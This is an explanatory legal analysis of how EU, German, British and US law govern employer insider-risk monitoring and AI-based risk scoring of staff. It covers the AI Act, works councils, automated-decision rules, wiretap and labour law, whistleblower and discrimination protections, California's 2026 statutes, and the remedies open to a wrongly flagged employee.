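Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The words of an email are not biometric data. The ban therefore stops an employer from using AI to detect anger in an employee's voice, but not from detecting it in her emails and adding it to her risk score. This distinction makes little sense from the employee's point of view, since the employer learns the same thing, or makes the same mistake, either way.

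The safety exception would not cover an employer who analysed voices to catch thieves. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the exception to protecting life and health, and exclude protecting property against theft or fraud.

The Act also permits high-risk systems under conditions. These include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A system that scores every employee's risk seems to fit this description, even if the vendor markets it as security software. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but not those that profile people, as risk scoring does.

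Vendors of such systems will have to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and design the product so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. The duty to state accuracy could provide much information that is now missing, because vendors publish few error rates.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in employment, National Law Review reports. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

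Older products may stay exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, and the amendments clarified its scope, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules apply to such a system only once its design changes significantly. Vendors update online software constantly, so they and the regulators will probably argue about which updates count as significant changes.

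### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if no one has proved that the technology causes harm. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An employer would therefore still need the council's agreement to introduce a risk score, even if it called the score a security measure.

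If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. If the employer switches the system on anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. Since 2021, the law has made it easier for councils to consult an expert on AI at the employer's expense.

At Ines's firm, the council could negotiate limits that an individual employee hardly could. It might accept file logs for the 50 people who can open the most valuable designs, but reject sentiment analysis. It could require the company to delete dismissed alerts after a month, publish false alarm rates for each shift, and get the council's approval for every new data source.

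A council exists only if employees elect one, and most small firms have none. A council may also accept more monitoring in exchange for benefits such as protection from redundancies, but it cannot give up employees' rights under the GDPR, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *K GmbH* (2024). The German survey discussed earlier found no sign that influential councils made monitoring less stressful, so the argument for councils is more about control over the system than about wellbeing.

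### Britain's looser rules on automated decisions

British employers have no comparable duty to reach agreement with staff. The ICO says employers "should" consult workers about monitoring, and it uses "should" for good practice and "must" for legal requirements.

Britain has also relaxed its version of Article 22, with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" (*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Employers may now generally let software make significant decisions about staff if they inform staff and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The main exception is for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or union membership, which software may not make alone unless strict conditions apply (UK GDPR, *Rights of the data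 subject*, as amended). A score that draws on employees' messages could easily break this rule.

The safeguards apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision, so whether they apply depends on what the analyst does. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator, the ICO, expects reviewers to understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. They must review the decision before it takes effect, and spot checks are not enough. One example of meaningful involvement is a personnel manager who reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness.

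A risk score, though, is harder to verify than lateness. British law requires anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. An analyst who can see a score of 92 but not the reasons for it would probably not count as meaningfully involved. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, but this provision could lead them to a similar result.

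Another change, a new legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests", helps security teams more directly. It covers purposes such as preventing or detecting crime, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. An employer using it does not have to weigh its interests against those of its staff. The monitoring must still be necessary, which an earlier version of the ICO's *Crime condition* defines as targeted, proportionate and "more than just useful".

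This basis only partly covers insider risk software. Most insiders who cause harm are careless, and carelessness is not usually a crime, so the employer would need another basis for much of what the software detects. An employer that relies on the new basis is also not allowed to let software make significant decisions alone.

The details remain unsettled. The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and in November the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject, according to *Automated decision-making* (2026) by the law firm Burges Salmon. Ministers can define meaningful human involvement by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, so the definition could change without a new act. In December, Hodge's *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring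 tools* (2026) reported growing fears that employers were too ready to mine workers' personal information.

### Two fines

In October 2020, Hamburg's data protection regulator fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million. Managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, often after informal chats. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, and the company used them in decisions about people's jobs. The practice became known only because a technical error briefly made the notes visible across the company.

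In December 2024, the French regulator CNIL fined a property company €40,000. The company's software treated several minutes without typing or mouse movement as inactivity and took regular screenshots, while cameras continuously filmed and recorded staff. The company had not carried out an impact assessment.

Neither employer was looking for insider threats, but the cases are relevant because H&M's notes resemble the personnel data used in risk scores, and some insider risk products take screenshots. The cases do not show how a regulator would treat an employer that had a credible security reason, told its staff about the monitoring and limited what it collected.

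### How much room security teams have

The GDPR requires companies to protect the personal data they hold, so some logging of who opens which files is close to compulsory. Its preamble also lists preventing fraud and securing networks as legitimate interests. An employer that tells staff about its file logs, restricts access to the logs and deletes them on schedule is unlikely to break any of the rules described here.

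No rule sets a maximum false positive rate. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a score can correctly record that an employee's downloads were unusual and still point to an innocent person. The AI Act's high-risk rules will require vendors to state how accurate their products are, but set no minimum precision. An employer could therefore comply with all these laws even if nearly all its alerts concerned harmless people.

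An employer can satisfy the duty to inform employees with a general notice that it monitors file use, so an employee would have to request her data to discover that an analyst had investigated her. In Britain, the employer can withhold information if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the detection of a crime. National security work falls largely outside both the GDPR and the AI Act, even though intelligence and defence bodies have some of the strongest reasons to look for insider threats.

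In Germany, employers can sometimes use evidence from unlawful monitoring to justify a dismissal, so an employer could be fined for the monitoring and still win in court. In 2017, the Federal Labour Court refused to consider evidence from a program that logged a web developer's every keystroke, because his employer had no concrete suspicion of wrongdoing when it installed the program. In 2023, the same court allowed video from an openly installed camera as evidence of deliberate misconduct, even if the recording had not fully complied with data protection law.

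## United States law on monitoring staff

American law gives private employers much more freedom to monitor staff than European law does, and it requires some employers to do so. *Executive Order 13587* (2011) requires every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. President Obama signed it after WikiLeaks had published hundreds of thousands of leaked military and diplomatic documents.

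Private contractors that hold classified information have a similar duty under *§ 117.7 Procedures* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), which requires them to gather, combine and report information that points to an actual or potential insider threat. They must inspect the programme themselves at least once a year. They must give government investigators an employee's personnel and security files on request, so a manager's poor review of an employee can become part of a security investigation.

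The duty to monitor computer use is narrower than the duty to have an insider threat programme. *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), lists user activity monitoring "on any classified IT system" among the minimum standards. A contractor with 1,000 staff, 50 of whom use such a system, does not have to monitor computer use by the other 950. Neither the order nor the contractor rule mentions risk scores or sets a limit on false alarms. DCSA's *Insider Threat* gives five principles for judging contractors' programmes, including training and user activity monitoring, but accuracy is not one of them.

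### Why notice usually settles the matter

The main federal limits on monitoring by most private employers come from the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part, the Wiretap Act, prohibits intercepting the contents of calls and messages, and another, the Stored Communications Act, prohibits unauthorised access to messages that a service provider is storing. Neither part stops an employer from keeping a record that an employee downloaded 340 drawings, because that record is not the content of a message.

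The Wiretap Act allows interception if one party to the message consents. Courts usually infer consent when staff keep using a system after clear notice that the employer monitors it. Unlike European regulators, American courts seldom ask whether the employee could have refused.

The notice has to cover the monitoring that the employer does. Carmie Watkins's employer had told its sales staff that it monitored sales calls, but a supervisor listened to a private call in which she discussed a job interview with another company. In 1983, a federal appeals court held that she had not consented to this, and that the employer could listen to a personal call only long enough to recognise it as one. An employer can avoid this problem by announcing that it monitors everything.

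The Stored Communications Act restricts employers even less, because it exempts whoever provides the message service. In 2003, another appeals court ruled that the insurer Nationwide could search its own server for the emails of an agent it suspected of disloyalty. The exemption does not cover private accounts. A New York court ruled in 2008 that a fitness company had broken the act by using a saved password to read a former employee's Hotmail messages.

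Some states are stricter. California generally requires every party to a confidential call to consent to its recording, so Ines's employer cannot rely on its computer policy alone to record her confidential calls with customers, who have not signed it. Public employers must also respect the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a police department's review of an officer's pager messages because it had a work-related purpose and was not excessive.

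### Surveillance of union activity

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to organise and to act together over pay and conditions, even if they have no union. The law does not protect managers, supervisors or government staff. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides cases, and a separate General Counsel prosecutes them.

An employer breaks the law by spying on union activity or by giving employees the impression that it does. In July 2026, the National Labor Relations Board found that a security guard acting for Amazon on Staten Island had unlawfully surveilled an employee's union activities, and that a second guard had created the impression of surveillance, according to the Board's summary (NLRB, 2026).

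This rule is hard to apply to insider risk software, because the software monitors everyone and its stated purpose is security. If Ines messages 40 colleagues about pay in one evening, the software may flag the burst even though nobody set out to find organisers. Firing her for the messages would be illegal, but running the software is probably legal. A classifier trained to find messages about unions would be much harder to defend.

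In October 2022, the General Counsel at the time tried to change this. In *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*, Abruzzo (2022) warned that constant surveillance could stop employees from exercising their rights or keeping their activity confidential. She proposed that the Board presume a violation whenever an employer's surveillance and management practices, taken together, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. An employer whose business need outweighed that harm would still normally have to tell staff which technologies it used and why.

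This would have brought much insider risk monitoring under the act, but it was only a prosecutor's plan. Her successor withdrew the memorandum on 14 February 2025 (NLRB, *General Counsel Memos*). Later that year, an administrative law judge noted that, when the memorandum was withdrawn, the Board had never held that merely maintaining a surveillance system broke the law (NLRB, decision JD-52-25).

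A federal appeals court in Washington had also rejected the Board's attempt to extend the impression-of-surveillance rule to video monitoring, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *NLRB's Recent Move to Reduce Employers' Ability to Monitor Employee Productivity*. The law firm, which advises employers, welcomed the ruling and noted that most cases under the rule involve employers who specifically tried to watch union activity.

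The present Board seems unlikely to revive Abruzzo's approach. In August 2026, the current General Counsel listed precedents that she wants the Board to reconsider, though Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, told regional offices to keep prosecuting under existing law in the meantime. By tradition, the Board overturns precedent only with three votes. *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (Baisden, Primm and Veneman, 2026) reports that the Senate had confirmed a third Republican member by August.

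Because the impression-of-surveillance rule depends on what employees perceive, an employer that monitors secretly is, perversely, less likely to break it than one that tells staff. Secretly spying on union activity is also illegal, but employees can hardly complain about software they don't know is there.

### When monitoring captures a whistleblower

Executive Order 13587 forbids insider threat programmes to "seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so an official whose agency breaks this rule must rely on other laws. A programme that looks for leaks can also capture protected messages by accident.

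The protection depends on who the whistleblower is and whom they tell.

| Whistleblower | Protected disclosures include | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most federal civil servants | Reports of illegality, gross waste or danger to the public, including reports to Congress and inspectors general | Classified information must go through approved channels |
| Intelligence staff | Reports to inspectors general and, by set procedures, to the intelligence committees of Congress | No protection for telling the press |
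| Staff of listed companies | Reports of suspected fraud to a manager, Congress or a federal agency | Other kinds of wrongdoing may fall outside the law |
| Anyone reporting securities violations | Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The stronger remedies require a report to the SEC itself |

No general rule requires an employer to delete or stop reading a protected message that its software has captured. Most of these laws apply to what the employer does next. A punished employee usually has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. In 2024, the Supreme Court confirmed in a case against the bank UBS that a financial whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

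Monitoring can help either side in a retaliation case. If an analyst opened Ines's email to the SEC on Monday and her manager suspended her on Tuesday, the audit log would show that the company knew about her report, which employees often struggle to prove. But a serious weakness in the protection is that the company could also search months of her records for a broken rule and present that as the real reason for suspending her.

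After the FDA's monitoring of its scientists became public in 2012, the Office of Special Counsel urged agencies to make sure their monitoring did not interfere with confidential disclosures to the Office or to inspectors general. An employer could follow this advice by excluding those offices' email addresses from its searches. It could also exclude the addresses of the SEC, whose rules forbid anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible violation. Software that automatically blocked an employee's email to the SEC because it had a confidential attachment might break that rule, even if nobody at the company had read the email.

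Copying documents is riskier for an employee than describing them. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an employee is not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. If Ines sent a regulator three drawings of a dangerous pump seal, the Act would probably protect her. The defence would be weaker if she took all 340 drawings. The software can count the drawings but can't determine how many she needed for her report.

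### Unequal flagging

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits discrimination by disability. Choosing suspects because of their ancestry, as whistleblowers accused the Commerce Department's security unit of doing, is the clearest violation. Software raises a harder problem because it can flag one group more often without using nationality or disability as an input. For example, it may flag employees who sign in while visiting family abroad, or a blind employee whose screen reader opens files in an unusual way.

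Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 100 of them born abroad. The software flags 12 of the foreign-born staff (12%) and 40 of the other 900 (4.4%). This gap is about 3.2 times the standard error expected if flags fell at random, and American courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard errors as evidence that chance is not the cause. At a company with 100 staff, the same percentages would give a gap of only about one standard error, so staff at small employers could hardly ever prove such a pattern from one year's alerts.

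If the gap is real and affects people's jobs, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The software's accuracy could then decide the case, because an employer that can't show that its score identifies thieves will struggle to justify using it. Even an employer that can show this may lose if the employees can point to an equally effective method with less unequal results, such as fixed rules for copying files.

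An alert that an analyst closes without further action is a weak basis for a claim, because it may not have changed the employee's working conditions. Federal enforcement has also declined. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. The order did not repeal the statute, so employees can still sue, but they have to pay for the statistical evidence themselves.

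Under disability law, an employer may ask employees about disabilities only when the question is job-related and necessary for the business. An employer that uses software to infer illness from web searches is arguably asking every employee that question. An employee whose condition makes her work odd hours could also request a reasonable accommodation, such as a baseline that takes her schedule into account, but she would have to know that the software was scoring her hours.

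### Scores from outside firms

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people rights over reports that other companies sell about them, including reports used for employment as well as loans. A risk score could be a "consumer report" if it comes from an outside firm that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people for paying clients, it bears on matters such as character or reputation, and the employer uses it to make decisions about staff.

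A vendor whose software uses only the employer's own logs can argue that it sells a tool and that the employer produces the score. A vendor that adds court records, debts or information from previous employers looks much more like a credit bureau. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned employers that scores of this kind could fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but the statute has not changed.

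If the act applies, the employer needs the employee's written permission to obtain the report. Before dismissing her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can dispute errors, and the firm that produced the report normally has 30 days to investigate. That firm must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". American law sets no standard this strict for an employer's own software.

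However, in 2003 Congress exempted investigations of suspected misconduct at work. Under the exemption, an employee gets only a summary of the report, and only after the employer has acted against her. An outside investigator who examines Ines's downloads after an alert probably qualifies. Continuous scoring of the whole workforce fits the exemption less well, since the employer does not yet suspect anyone. Such scoring probably needs employees' permission if the rest of the act applies.

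### State laws on notice and automated decisions

Since May 2022, New York has required private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor phones, email or internet use. Employees must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must post it where staff can see it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, which does not limit what employers collect. A signed acknowledgement helps an employer prove consent under the Wiretap Act.

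California has gone further with SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is a narrower successor to SB 7, which would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He shared the concerns of the bill's author but considered the rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

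The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) covers systems whose scores, classifications or recommendations help people make decisions. It excludes firewalls, antivirus software and "identity and access management tools". An insider risk score fits that last exclusion poorly because it rates a person's conduct rather than just controlling who can sign in, though some vendors may still claim the exclusion.

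If an employer relies primarily on a score to discipline or dismiss an employee, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the score if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and, on request, describe the data about the employee that the system used.

The duty to corroborate has a large gap because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score. An investigator who rechecks the chart of Ines's downloads and finds it odd would apparently satisfy the law without calling her manager about a tender. In the earlier example of 100 false suspects, a reviewer who worked this way wrongly confirmed 80, compared with 5 for a reviewer whose errors were independent. The law allows witness interviews and other evidence but does not require them.

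The duties to corroborate, notify and describe the data also apply only to discipline and dismissal, and not when a score leads to an investigation, a blocked account or a lost promotion. The act bans some uses whatever the outcome, such as inferring an employee's religion or breaking civil rights law. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gave workers stronger rights to receive a copy of up to 12 months of their data and to sue for damages, but lawmakers removed both. The final act relies on the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors for enforcement, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. It does make cases easier to prove, because once someone shows that the employer used such a system to discipline an employee, the employer must show that it complied or did not rely primarily on the score.

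A second law signed the same day, AB 1883, bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or infer employees' emotions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026). The European ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, but the California ban also appears to cover a language model that looks for anger in emails, because the definition in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) includes tools that collect communications. It might not cover a simple search for angry words, because the law applies only to tools that use AI.

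The legislature also dropped a provision that would have mattered to union organisers. According to a California Assembly analysis, a draft of AB 1883 would have banned employers from using surveillance tools to infer who was engaging in protected activity. SB 947 bars employers from using a system to "predict and take adverse action" against workers for exercising their rights. Read literally, this allows employers to make the prediction if they do not act on it.

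Newsom also signed AB 1331, which bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored all three bills. SB 947 and AB 1883 exempt systems that employers reasonably need to comply with federal rules or contracts for national security work. Cleared contractors could probably use the exemption for the insider threat programmes the government requires, though not for scoring staff on unrelated commercial projects.

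Two sets of California regulations from 2025 add to these laws. Rules against discrimination by AI at work took effect on 1 October 2025, according to MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation*. The state's privacy agency also completed rules on automated decisions, which employers must follow from January 2027. These rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so they may not cover an employer whose analysts make the decisions themselves.

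### What a wrongly flagged employee can do

If Ines worked at her company's American site and it suspended her over the 340 drawings when she was only pricing a tender, her innocence alone would not protect her job. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for a mistaken reason or no reason, unless a law or contract forbids it. She would have to find out what happened and then look for a rule the employer had broken.

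1. She should ask for the reason in writing, along with the monitoring policy and anything she signed. Federal law gives private employees no general right to see a risk score. Several states let them inspect their personnel files, though an alert may be stored elsewhere. In California, she can also ask a larger company for the personal information it holds about her, and from July 2027 for a description of the data behind a decision based primarily on a score.
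2. She should ask whether an outside firm supplied the score or a report. If the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies, she can get a copy and dispute it. If the exemption for misconduct investigations applies, she can at least demand a summary after the company has punished her.
3. She should give the company evidence that the software did not have, such as the tender documents and her manager's request. If she belongs to a union, she can insist on having a representative at any interview that she reasonably believes may lead to discipline. Most union contracts also require just cause for dismissal, so the employer would have to justify its suspicion to an arbitrator. For a private employee, this is probably the best protection available.
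4. She should check whether the employer had an unlawful reason or used an unlawful method, and complain before the deadline.
5. If she sues, her lawyers can demand the alert, the logs and records of how the company treated colleagues with similar scores. This may be her first chance to see them. Many employment contracts require private arbitration, where she may get fewer documents.

| Ground for complaint | Where she would go first | Usual deadline |
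|---|---|---|
| Punishment for union or other collective activity | NLRB | 6 months |
| Discrimination | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 180 days, or 300 in most states |
| Punishment for reporting fraud at a listed company | Department of Labor | 180 days |
| Unlawful interception or access to messages | Court | 2 years from when she could have discovered it |
| Failure to follow the credit-reporting rules | Court | 2 years from discovery, and at most 5 from the violation |

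The shorter deadlines are a problem for an employee who learns only a year later that she missed a promotion because of an alert. If the company dismisses her, she may learn something sooner by applying for unemployment benefits. If the employer opposes her claim by alleging misconduct, it normally has to support the allegation, and she can respond at a hearing.

Tenured federal civil servants generally have stronger rights. Before removing one for misconduct, an agency must usually give 30 days' notice, show the evidence it relies on and consider a reply. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. However, according to *Agencies have a new question to answer about employee misconduct* (Pedersen, 2026), new rules could give agencies another way to act on misconduct that continuous vetting uncovers.

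Employees who need a security clearance have less recourse if an alert leads the government to revoke it. They normally receive a statement of reasons and can reply. But in a 1988 case about a laborer at a naval submarine base, the Supreme Court ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board may not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. When a civil servant loses a job over a clearance, the board can check whether the agency followed the required procedure, but not whether the suspicion was justified.
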